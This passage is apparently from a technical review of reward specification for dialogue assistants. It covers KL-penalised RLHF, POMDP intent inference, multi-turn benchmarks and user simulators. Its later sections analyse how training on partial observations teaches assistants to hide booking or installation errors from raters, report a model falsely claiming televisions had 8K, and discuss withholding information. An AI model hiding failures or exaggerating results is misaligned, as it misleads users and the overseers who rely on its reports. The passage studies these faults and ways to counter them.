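If the summary keeps everything the history reveals about *Y*, the right side is zero and nothing is lost. When the summary loses more information, the bound is very loose. Suppose the two languages are equally likely, the summary drops the instruction, and nothing later reveals it. Then *I* is ln 2, or about 0.69. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each reply in the right language and 0 otherwise, the bound is about 118. The actual loss is 5, because the expected return is 5 when guessing and 10 when the language is known. Even if rewards could be as low as −1, returns here could not differ by more than 20, so the bound is informative only when *I* is below 0.02.

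Jeong and colleagues use the bound to motivate a training method. A second model scores each summary by how well it predicts *Y*, which gives feedback at every step rather than only at the end. A summariser could earn a high score by inventing plausible details, so another part of the reward favours summaries that share information with the text they replace. In their experiments, *Y* is either the answers to questions about a document or the state of a simulated user. The method works only for what the designer includes in *Y*, so it does not directly protect a standing instruction that was left out.

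*RECAP* (2026) avoids defining *Y*. It gives more credit to summaries that keep the agent's behaviour closer to what it would be with the full context. This could protect instructions that no designer anticipated, but only those the agent would have followed with the full context. If the agent was already ignoring an instruction, leaving it out of the summary doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so the summary loses no credit.

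### Preferences about the mix of answers

A score for each complete transcript still cannot express every preference about a policy. An airline may accept formal or informal language but want its assistant to address all travellers in the same way. Either style is acceptable in a single conversation, so the preference is about consistency across conversations. The same problem arose in the apology example, with two messages instead of two travellers.

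Preferences about the distribution of answers raise a similar difficulty. Suppose two replacement flights to Lyon, one at nine and one at ten, are equally good for a traveller, and the airline wants the assistant to recommend each half the time. If it recommends the nine o'clock flight with probability *p*, the expected reward is

*p* *r*(nine) + (1 − *p*) *r*(ten).

Expected reward is linear in *p*. If the rewards differ, the best policy always recommends the flight with the higher reward. If they are equal, every value of *p* is equally good. An even mix can therefore tie for best, but it can never be the only optimal policy. Over single conversations, the airline's preference violates the independence axiom, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be as good as either.

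RLHF usually adds a penalty that changes this result. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty measures how far the trained policy has moved from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. For a given prompt, let π(*y*) and π_ref(*y*) be the probabilities that the trained model and the reference give to response *y*. Training maximises

Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)),

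where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, and log is the natural logarithm.

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain. The rate at which the objective changes with π(*y*) is *r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) − β, so this must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

*r*(*y*) = β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + constant,

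where the constant depends only on the prompt. Equivalently, π(*y*) is proportional to π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β). The penalty makes the objective strictly concave, so there is only one optimum. The designer can therefore choose any mix of the responses that the reference produces and compute a reward that makes it uniquely optimal. (In their background section, Rafailov and colleagues print this relation without β in the exponent and with a different constant, but their later formulas agree with the version here.)

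The penalty also splits into one term per token, because the log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. With a discount of 1, the bandit and token formulations therefore have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues call it a contradiction that RLHF learns its reward as a bandit but optimises it token by token. This mismatch affects training but doesn't change which preference the objective expresses.

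The relation helps interpret direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. After DPO, each token has an implied reward of β log(π/π_ref). In one example, a summary of a post about a job offer was altered to change the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The token rewards singled out the altered words, but one example doesn't measure their accuracy. The derivation also assumes that each token leads to exactly one next state. When a user's unpredictable replies come between the model's turns, the token rewards no longer add up to the total reward plus a constant, because they leave out how much better or worse those replies were than expected.

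Returning to the two flights, suppose the reference model recommends the nine o'clock flight 80% of the time and β = 1. For an even mix, the rewards have to differ by

*r*(nine) − *r*(ten) = log(0.5/0.8) − log(0.5/0.2) = −1.39.

The nine o'clock flight must have a reward 1.39 lower, even though both flights are equally good. The reward is therefore no longer a utility, because it combines what people want with a correction for the reference model's output probabilities. The correction changes with β, and at β = 0.1 the difference between the two rewards is only 0.14.

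Raters who judge the flights honestly will not supply this correction. If they are indifferent, they choose each flight half the time, so the Bradley–Terry scores are equal and the trained model keeps recommending the nine o'clock flight 80% of the time. They would have to choose the ten o'clock flight in 80% of comparisons to produce a difference of 1.39. If a developer starts another round of training from the model that now recommends each flight half the time, and keeps the corrected reward, the assistant will recommend the nine o'clock flight only 20% of the time.

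The KL penalty doesn't help when the assistant must address all travellers in the same way, because it cannot reward combinations of choices made in response to different prompts. The designer has to extend the episode over many conversations and record in the state how the assistant addressed earlier travellers. The same approach works for the flights if the airline wants an even mix only because it doesn't want one of them to fill up. The state can include the number of seats left on each flight, and an ordinary reward can then favour the emptier one.

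## When the user's intent is hidden from the model

A designer can add the number of seats left on a flight to the state because the airline's database records it. What a traveller wants isn't in any database, so the assistant has to infer it from what the traveller says, and the designer has to specify how the two are related.

### Writing the problem down

In the earlier example, a traveller writes "I need to change my booking". We assume here that this can mean only two things. The numbers below are invented.

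| What the designer writes down | In the example |
|---|---|
| The possible intents | A new date or a name correction |
| Their prior probabilities, given the opening message | 0.6 for a new date, 0.4 for a name correction |
| How users speak, given their intent | Asked which change they mean, 90% of travellers name the right one and 10% the other |
| The reward for each pair of intent and answer | 1 if they match, −1 if they don't |

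Each question reduces the reward by 0.1, the conversation ends when the assistant answers, and rewards are not discounted. The prior probabilities and the reliability of replies are factual claims about travellers, so a designer can get them wrong even with a perfect understanding of what people prefer.

Let *b*(*i*) be the assistant's current probability for intent *i*. It asks question *a* and receives reply *o*. The probability that the intent is *i* and the reply is *o* is *b*(*i*) Pr(*o* | *i*, *a*). Dividing by the total probability of that reply gives the new belief:

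*b*′(*i*) = *b*(*i*) Pr(*o* | *i*, *a*) / Σ*ⱼ* *b*(*j*) Pr(*o* | *j*, *a*).

If the traveller replies "the date", the probability that they want a new date rises from 0.6 to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04) = 0.93. If they reply "the name", the probability that they want a name correction rises from 0.4 to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) = 0.86.

A user's intent can also change during a conversation. *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (2013) gives the general rule for updating beliefs about the hidden state. The rule first predicts how the state may have changed, then weights each possibility by how well it explains the user's reply.

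The update formula also shows why the assistant needs only the belief to choose its next message. Suppose two different transcripts lead to the same belief. The expected reward of an action *a* is Σ *b*(*i*) *R*(*i*, *a*), which is the same after both. The probability of each reply, Σ *b*(*i*) Pr(*o* | *i*, *a*), is also the same. Any given reply then turns the two equal beliefs into equal beliefs again. Every plan therefore has the same value after either transcript, which is why one can treat the POMDP as an MDP over beliefs. Its optimal value satisfies

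*V*(*b*) = max*ₐ* [Σ*ᵢ* *b*(*i*) *R*(*i*, *a*) + Σ*ₒ* Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*) *V*(*b*′)],

where *V* is zero once the conversation has ended.

This argument assumes that a reply depends only on the intent and the latest question. If travellers answer carelessly the second time, or mind being asked twice, the state must also include the number of questions asked so far. Even with these simplifications, solving a POMDP exactly over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

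### When a question is worth its cost

If the assistant answers at once, its best guess is a new date, which is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it asks first, whichever intent the traveller names becomes the more likely one. The assistant then follows the reply and is right 90% of the time, so asking is worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7.

Let *p* be the probability of the likelier intent before any question. Answering at once is worth 2*p* − 1, while asking and following the reply is worth 0.7 whatever *p* is, so asking is better only when *p* is below 0.85. If replies are right with probability *q* and asking reduces the reward by *c*, the threshold is *q* − *c*/2.

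These figures assume the assistant can ask at most one question. If it could ask again, and errors in the replies were independent, the threshold would rise to about 0.92, because the assistant could check a surprising reply before acting on it.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected utility of the best outcome after the reply, minus that of the best outcome without it. Here that is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, well above the cost of 0.1. The value depends on what the user wants the result for. In the paper's example, someone requests a picture of a family having breakfast. Asking what wood the table is made of is probably a waste of time, unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

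The assumed prior alone can determine the assistant's behaviour. If the designer assumes that 90% of these travellers want a new date when the true share is 60%, the assistant never asks and earns 0.2 per conversation instead of 0.7. If the designer assumes 60% and the true share is 95%, the assistant always asks and earns 0.7 instead of 0.9. The reward table is correct in both cases, so an auditor who checks only the rewards will find nothing wrong.

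Scoring each message by itself can also remove the incentive to ask. Suppose a rater gives a question 0 because it solves nothing, while a guess at a new date scores 0.2 on average. Training then favours the guess. With two intents, this happens at any prior except exactly 0.5, where the two tie, because the better guess has an expected score of 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of the more likely intent. With many intents, the best guess can have a negative expected score, so the assistant might ask. But it would stop once one intent became more likely than not, when another question would often still be worth asking.

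The correct score for asking the question is 0.7, which is the expected result of the whole conversation if the assistant then acts sensibly on the reply.

### Dialogue systems with hand-built intents

Researchers formulated problems of this kind long before large language models, mainly because speech recognition was poor. *Planning and Acting under Uncertainty*, which went online in 2013, explains that an MDP-based system cannot deal with a user whose intention differs from the words the system recognised. The paper's dialogue manager puts the user's intentions in the hidden state of a POMDP. Jason Williams and Steve Young published a POMDP framework for spoken dialogue in 2007, and Young and others reviewed the field in 2013.

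Designers of these dialogue systems listed the intents by hand. The usual scheme, slot filling, represents the user's goal as a form with entries, or slots, such as destination and date. According to *A Survey on Dialogue Systems* (2017), rule-based systems made frequent errors because the most likely reading is not always the one the user meant. Statistical systems instead kept a probability distribution over the values of each slot.

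The difficulty was the size of the state space. A form with an origin, a destination and a date already allows about 14.5 million goals if there are 200 airports and a year of dates. One remedy was to split the state into parts. *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* separates the user's last utterance, the user's intention and the context, and uses one model of how intentions change and another of what users say. Other researchers approximated the solution. *A Probabilistic Framework for Representing Dialog Systems and Entropy-Based Dialog Management* (2015) cites work on compressing the belief, on point-based value iteration, which plans for a sample of beliefs, and on Gaussian processes, which estimate the value of one belief from the values of similar ones.

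Later systems used neural networks for this tracking. In *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Systems with Large Action Spaces* (2018), the belief covers the user's goals, short-term intents and the dialogue history, and a recurrent network usually estimates it. Including the history keeps the state Markov.

An auditor of such a system could read its list of intents and its probabilities, but the system had no good response to a request whose intent was not on the list. A language model can respond to almost any request, but it has no list of intents or stated prior for an auditor to read.

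### How language models cope with missing details

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured what happens when a request arrives in pieces. They split each of 600 complete instructions into "shards". In one instruction, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out when he will have 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long the boy needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then reveals at most one more shard per turn.

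The study simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries. Scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces. The paper also describes the loss as a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a smaller relative drop. When the models received all the pieces at once as a list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

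Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per model and setting. A model's score in its best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong attempts. Splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem in the two models they tested for this. Repeating everything the user had said so far at each turn raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it got with the complete instruction.

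A lack of information cannot explain most of this loss. The simulated user supplies the next piece even if the model never asks a question, so by the last turn the transcript contains everything in the complete instruction. An exact belief about the user's intent would therefore be the same in both cases. The benchmark measures whether models use what users tell them more than whether they ask questions.

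In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models. The losses, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Model | Loss when the instruction arrives in pieces |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.137 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.224 |

These losses are absolute, so they cannot be compared with the 39%. The absolute losses also differ between the studies, since GPT-4o's scores in the original study imply a loss of about 0.28. In the repeat, GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 29% less than GPT-4o, and Grok 4.5 also lost less. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B lost more, although they too are newer than GPT-4o. All four newer models still lost some performance.

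Li and colleagues also tested how much a model's own earlier messages mislead it. They replaced each of those messages with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but on tasks with a right or wrong result, 51% of 595 failures became successes and 15% of 1,329 successes became failures.

An assistant that updates its beliefs correctly does not treat its own guess as evidence of what the user wants, and uses the guess only to interpret a reply that may refer to it. The rescued failures suggest that models often treat their guesses as if the user had confirmed them. But programming scores fell by 0.133 after the replacement, probably because an earlier draft can contain useful work. Deleting all of the assistant's messages is therefore a poor remedy.

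Other 2026 tests had similar results. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) found that letting models retrieve documents does not remove the loss, and that the highest-scoring models are not always the most robust. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the next, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Harder follow-up questions may explain some of the drop.

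### Whether models ask the right questions

Dai, He and colleagues (2026) test the use of questions more directly in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*. The hidden state contains a full task description and a record of how much of it the user has made clear. The assistant sees only the conversation. In one shopping task, the simulated user wants a toy excavator but begins with "I need something to keep him busy". After each turn, the assistant ranks 15 candidate descriptions in a separate thread, so that the list gives it no hints in the main conversation.

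The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, the models ranked the right description first in 22% of shopping tasks, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of command-line tasks by the time they stopped asking questions. Random guessing would score about 7%. GPT-5.4 stopped asking after about two turns in every domain. All models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the results may understate what they can do.

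Dai and colleagues also had 50 people play the assistant, using five products and a less vague opening request. The participants identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with about 25% for the median model and 36.9% for the best one. With so few sessions, their lead over the best model is little more than one standard error, but their lead over the median model is much clearer.

### Training on the whole conversation

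Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, argue that single-turn rewards make models passive, and replace them with an estimate of how the conversation will turn out. After each candidate message, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The candidate's score is the average reward of these continuations. In the airline example, this method would correctly give the question about 0.7 and the immediate guess 0.2.

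The paper's reward for a conversation combines success at the task, a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant was, and a penalty for length. The researchers trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the same model instructed to ask follow-up questions. In the version that improved the most on mathematics, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and the time spent was 10.4% lower. The paper also reports a 46.3% rise in interactivity, but this is weaker evidence because a language model rated it and the training reward already included a similar rating.

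Simulating the future of a conversation for every message takes a lot of compute. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the hidden information directly. In its programming task, the assistant gets a short description of a function and has up to ten rounds to ask about the rest before hidden tests check its code. During training, a critic with access to the reference solution scores each turn, while the assistant has access only to the conversation. The method raised success rates by 6 percentage points over other multi-turn training methods.

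Scores from a critic who knows what the traveller wants can still favour asking over guessing, but only if training keeps the sizes of the scores. If the traveller wants a new date, the critic scores the guess "new date" at 1 and the question at 0.7. If the traveller wants a name correction, the critic scores the guess at −1 and the question again at 0.7. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for the two cases, the guess averages 0.2 and the question 0.7. But if the designer records only which message scored higher, the guess wins 60% of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them will score guessing above asking.

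Pranav M R and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to ask about pictures. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. A simulated user knew the whole description but revealed only what the model asked about. The reward was the share of removed details that appeared in the model's final description.

When allowed one question per missing detail, the original model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. Without questions, each recovered about 14%, so the improvement came from better questions, not better guesses. In a preregistered study, 76 people used both models to reproduce a picture they could see. The trained model's descriptions and images came closer to the target, although people answered an average of 2.8 questions with it, compared with 4.9 with the original.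 Its questions were longer, but the rounds took less time overall.

The trained model did worse when it had to decide when to stop. It usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. This isn't surprising, because during training the environment set the number of questions and the reward included no penalty for asking, so the model never practised the choice that the 0.85 threshold describes. The study covers only one kind of task and one small model.

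Dai and colleagues trained that choice, with a reward for identifying the right task and a small penalty for each turn. The small model Qwen3.5-9B improved from 15.2% to 23.6% on shopping tasks, and the share of cases in which it was confident but wrong fell from 53% to 19%. This is progress, particularly on overconfidence, but the trained model still picked the wrong product in about three quarters of the tasks.

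### The simulated user as part of the specification

All of these methods train on conversations with simulated users. In a POMDP, the simulator supplies the probability of each reply given the user's intent, so choosing a simulator is part of defining the problem. If the simulator replies differently from real users, the assistant learns to solve a different problem from the one it will face in use.

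Suppose 80% of travellers want a new date. A simulated traveller answers the assistant's question correctly 99% of the time, but a real one, reading in a hurry, is correct only 75% of the time. In simulation, asking is worth 0.88 and answering without asking is worth 0.6, so training teaches the assistant to ask and follow the reply. With real travellers, that policy is worth only 0.4, less than the 0.6 from answering without asking.

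Simulated users can differ greatly from real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. On an index from 0 to 100 that measures how closely behaviour, task outcomes and ratings match those of people, the human participants scored 92.7 against one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. GPT-4o-mini, which plays the user in the experiments by Laban and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, scored 72.1.

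The simulators were too helpful. They gave more details at once than people did, were more polite and rarely lost patience. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of people's. The same customer service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. More capable models did not reliably make better simulators. In a small test, a prompt based on these findings made some features more realistic but lowered the overall index from 70.9 to 64.6.

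The benchmark's reward, which checks whether the final database matches the expected one, was also inaccurate. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations it scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those it scored as successes. Better simulation of what users say cannot correct this kind of error.

Some simulators do pass a check against real people. When Dai and colleagues replaced their simulated shoppers with people, three assistants found the right product 40.9% of the time, almost the same as the 42.0% with simulated shoppers. But these people already knew exactly what they wanted, so the check doesn't cover users who work out what they want along the way. For example, someone planning a holiday may have no preferred date until the assistant mentions the prices. Few simulators represent such users. *IntentRL* (2026),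 which trains an agent to clarify research requests, assumes that the user's intent is complete and fixed from the start.

### Whether a large model needs an explicit belief

A sceptic may reply that large language models can infer what people mean without a list of intents or a separate calculation of probabilities, because they have learned from vast numbers of conversations.

This is right as a claim about how to build the assistant. The belief is a function of the transcript, so a model that reads the whole transcript can in principle act exactly as if it had calculated the belief. The picture assistant built by Pranav M R and colleagues learned to ask good questions without outputting a probability.

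The evidence on how well models infer intent in practice is mixed. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues gave models transcripts of conversations in which people had acted as the assistant, and asked the models to name the product. The models' median accuracy was 49.5%, about twice what they achieved with their own conversations and slightly above the people's 48%. So the models could infer the intent once somebody had asked useful questions, but they were weak at asking such questions themselves.

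Laban and colleagues' results are less favourable, because the models they tested failed even though the transcript contained every detail. This is possibly because those transcripts also contained the models' own wrong attempts, while the replayed ones contained a person's questions. Choosing among 15 products is also easier than writing a correct program. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss in performance to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, not to a lack of capability. They report that their method of closing this gap reduces the loss considerably.

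Even if implicit inference were perfect, the designer's choice of training conversations and reward would still implicitly set a prior, a model of how users speak and a penalty for asking. If 90% of the travellers in those conversations wanted a new date, the assistant would learn to answer without asking, even though nobody had written down a prior of 0.9.

An auditor can partly recover these assumptions by having the model rank the possible intents in a separate thread after each turn, as Dai and colleagues did, and checking whether its confidence matches its accuracy. The auditor can also vary how strongly the opening message points to one intent and note where the assistant stops asking questions. Suppose it stops when the true share is 0.6, though the stated costs imply a threshold of 0.85. If the confidence in its ranking is also near 0.6, the auditor should look at how training rewarded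 questions. If that confidence is 0.95, the fault is more likely in the mix of travellers the model learned from.

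## When the raters see only part of what happened

So far the assistant has lacked information about the traveller, but the raters can lack information too. Suppose the assistant knows that the traveller wants the ten o'clock flight to Lyon, and it sends the change to the airline's booking system, which sometimes rejects changes. The raters read only the conversation, and the assistant decides whether the error message appears there. Better guesses about the traveller's intent do not help, because the raters still don't know what the assistant knows about the booking.

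If the change succeeds 70% of the time, and raters give 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, an assistant that shows every error scores 0.7 on average. If it hides every error, all conversations look clean. Raters who believe that 90% of clean conversations end in a successful change will score each one at 0.9. Training then favours hiding errors, although no more travellers get their flight. Travellers are probably worse off, since one who knows about the failure can ring the airline.

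The raters don't have to be gullible for this to happen. Suppose 30 of every 100 conversations contained an error, and the assistant originally hid about 8 of them. Then 78 conversations looked clean and 70 of those were successes, so the raters were correct to believe that a clean-looking conversation had a 90% chance of being a success. The average score was 0.78 × 0.9, or about 0.7, which matched the true success rate. Training then taught the assistant to hide all 30 errors, which made the raters' belief false even though the raters had not changed.

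### Scoring what the raters believe

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general model of this problem. An episode is a sequence of states *s* with a true return *G*(*s*). The raters receive only observations *o*, and their belief *B*(*s* | *o*) gives a probability to each sequence of states that could lie behind them. It may come from the kind of updating described for the assistant, but the model allows any distribution. If each sequence always produces the same observations *O*(*s*), the raters' score for an episode is

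*G*_obs(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) *G*(*s*′),

where the sum is over all sequences *s*′. The raters choose between episodes according to the Bradley–Terry model, applied to these scores.

With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF recovers *G*_obs up to a constant. Training therefore maximises a policy's average *G*_obs, written *J*_obs, instead of its average true return *J*. In the booking example, the policy that hides errors has a *J*_obs of 0.9 and a *J* of 0.7.

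The two averages would agree if the raters knew exactly which policy produced the episodes and reasoned perfectly. The raters would then score clean conversations from the assistant that hides everything at 0.7. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic, and changes in the policy during training make it even less likely.

They measure the raters' mistakes with two quantities. The overestimation error of an episode is the amount by which *G*_obs exceeds *G*, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which *G* exceeds *G*_obs, or zero. Averaging over a policy's episodes gives *E*⁺ and *E*⁻. They then define two faults relative to a reference policy:

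- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher *E*⁺ and a higher *J*_obs than the reference.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower *E*⁻ and a lower *J* than the reference.

A policy with the first fault makes its results look better than they are. One with the second gives up real value to correct an unfavourable impression. A doctoral student does the same when they spend the whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work and leave no time to plan the next step. Neither definition refers to intentions.

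The main theorem assumes that the states determine the observations. Under this assumption, a policy that is optimal under *J*_obs but not under *J* must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is optimal under *J* but not under *J*_obs.

The theorem follows from the identity *J*_obs − *J* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻, which holds for every policy. The policy that RLHF selects has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J* than the truly optimal one, so its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ is larger. Either its *E*⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its *E*⁻ is lower, which is overjustification. The theorem classifies the possible faults but does not show how common or serious they are.

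### Why suspicion is not enough

Lang and colleagues test whether more suspicious raters would solve the problem. In their example, raters read the log of an agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics card. The returns below include a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure.

| What happens | What the log contains | True return |
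|---|---|---|
| The agent installs the drivers and stops | Drivers installed | 1 |
| It also installs CUDA | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the agent shows the error | Drivers installed, then an error | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | Drivers installed | −5 |

The first and last rows produce the same log. If raters think there is a probability *p* that this log hides a failure, they score it at 1 − 6*p*. That is higher than the −4 for a visible error whenever *p* is below 5/6, so below that threshold, training favours hiding an error over reporting it.

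Very suspicious raters cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. Stopping after the drivers is then best, with a return of 1, while trying openly has an expected return of 0.1 × 11 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.5. But raters with *p* = 0.9 score the log from stopping at −4.4, because they suspect it hides a failed installation. Trying openly still scores −2.5 on average, and trying with errors hidden scores about −2.9, so RLHF selects the open attempt.

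Changing how suspicious the raters are would not make RLHF choose to stop. An attempt with errors hidden produces the same log as stopping if it fails and a much better log if it succeeds, so it always scores higher. Telling raters to be more sceptical can therefore replace deceptive inflation with overjustification, but it never leads to the right policy.

### What comparisons cannot settle

A developer who knew the raters' beliefs could try to infer the true returns from their choices. If the raters observe everything, the developer can use the choice probabilities to calculate the difference in return between any two episodes. If the raters observe only part of what happened, the developer can recover only the average return over the episodes that could have produced each observation.

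In the booking example, let a visible failure have a return of 0. The comparisons then show that a clean conversation is worth 0.9, so

0.9 *G*(success) + 0.1 *G*(hidden failure) = 0.9.

The intended values, 1 for a success and 0 for a hidden failure, satisfy this equation, but so do 0 for a success and 9 for a hidden failure. With the second pair, the best policy would be to fail every time and hide it. Raters with either pair of values would make exactly the same choices, so no amount of comparison data can rule out the second.

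Lang and colleagues show exactly when two return functions produce the same comparisons. This happens if and only if the functions differ by a constant plus some function *G*′. The function *G*′ must be the return of some reward on the states, and its average under the raters' belief must be zero for every observation. They call the set of all such functions *G*′ the ambiguity.

The second property means that the limits of Markov rewards can help here by leaving fewer candidates. In another of the paper's examples, an agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. But the rewards for the individual states also appear in episodes with unambiguous logs. Those episodes determine the return from stopping, and the average return over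 the episodes that fit the ambiguous log then gives the return from a silent success.

This is not possible in the CUDA example. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the comparisons determine only the average of the two returns. A reward that fits every comparison could still give an enormous bonus for success with error messages off, which would teach the agent to switch them off.

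### Modelling beliefs and showing raters more

Lang and colleagues ran a first test of correcting for beliefs, using a simulated rater in four versions of the two software examples. Standard RLHF didn't find the best policy in any of them. A method that was given the rater's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the ambiguity remained and the agent kept hiding errors. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful cases, and the researchers attribute that success to luck.

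They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. But someone still has to find out what raters believe after each possible transcript, and nobody has beliefs about the complete state of a computer. They suggest modelling what raters expect about the few features that matter, which for the airline could be whether the new booking exists.

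Showing raters more of what happened avoids having to model their beliefs. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheap ones, or letting raters question the model, but they don't test either idea.

The booking example shows that occasional inspection may not be enough. Suppose inspectors check the booking system after 10% of conversations and score any hidden failure at 0, while the other raters continue to believe in a success rate of 90%. Hiding errors then has an average score of 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.88, still well above 0.7. The designer could score hidden failures much lower than visible ones, but at this rate of inspection the score would have to be below −6 to remove the advantage of hiding errors. A less extreme solution is to tell the raters what the inspectors found. Once they know that only 70% of clean conversations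 are successes, hiding errors no longer raises the average score.

Better still, the software could copy every reply from the booking system into the raters' view, so that the assistant no longer controls what they see. This is easy for one database but much harder for an agent that reads hundreds of web pages, because raters will not have time to read them all.

### Judging after the consequences

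Raters can also wait to judge a response until they know the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with language models that advise people on products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the assistant has a table of three products with prices and features. The customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and has to ask the assistant about it.

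Under standard feedback, the customer rates the assistant right after the conversation. Under hindsight feedback, the customer decides whether to buy, a language model simulates what they discover about the product, and then the customer rates the assistant. An assistant can get a higher immediate rating by raising the customer's expectations. Exaggeration doesn't help under hindsight feedback, because the simulated outcome depends on the product the customer chose and not on how the assistant described it. According to Liang and colleagues, this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, as long as its predictions don't depend on what the assistant said.

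They trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,000 comparisons per task, using Llama-3.1-70B as both customer and simulator. They scored the true utility of each outcome as −1 if the product lacked the required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings increased satisfaction while true utility fell below zero. In one conversation, the trained model claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on hindsight feedback increased both satisfaction and true utility.

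The researchers then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

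An auditor who had only the immediate ratings would consider the two models equally good. The model trained on hindsight also did better on other tasks, though by a smaller margin. On hallucination tests from the TrustLLM benchmark, the untrained model averaged 0.44, the model trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.43, and the model trained on hindsight averaged 0.50.

This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but the setting was favourable. Each customer had a clear requirement, the outcome was known at once, and in the human study the assistant's replies were written in advance. People who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they could not use their second rating to penalise an assistant that had talked them out of a good purchase. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be too simple for processes with many stages. The method also cannot reveal a harm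 that the simulator leaves out.

### When hiding information is part of the best policy

In all these methods, people judge the assistant from outside the decision problem. An assistance game instead makes the person a second player. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study the version where neither player sees everything. The person and the assistant share one reward, but only the person knows the parameters that determine it. They receive separate observations, and each can affect what the other observes.

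Because the assistant maximises the person's actual reward, it has no reason to seek a good rating. Even so, it may have reasons to withhold information. Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if some other action has the same effects on the world and the reward but gives the person more information. They identify three incentives for such actions, which the following invented examples illustrate:

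- The assistant knows that one flight will probably be cancelled, and it can communicate only through the list of flights it displays. Leaving that flight out steers the traveller away from it.
- The traveller always picks whatever looks best at the moment and never states a preference. By hiding the prices, the assistant can learn which departure time the traveller prefers.
- The traveller makes more mistakes when comparing forty flights than when comparing three, so the assistant shows only three.

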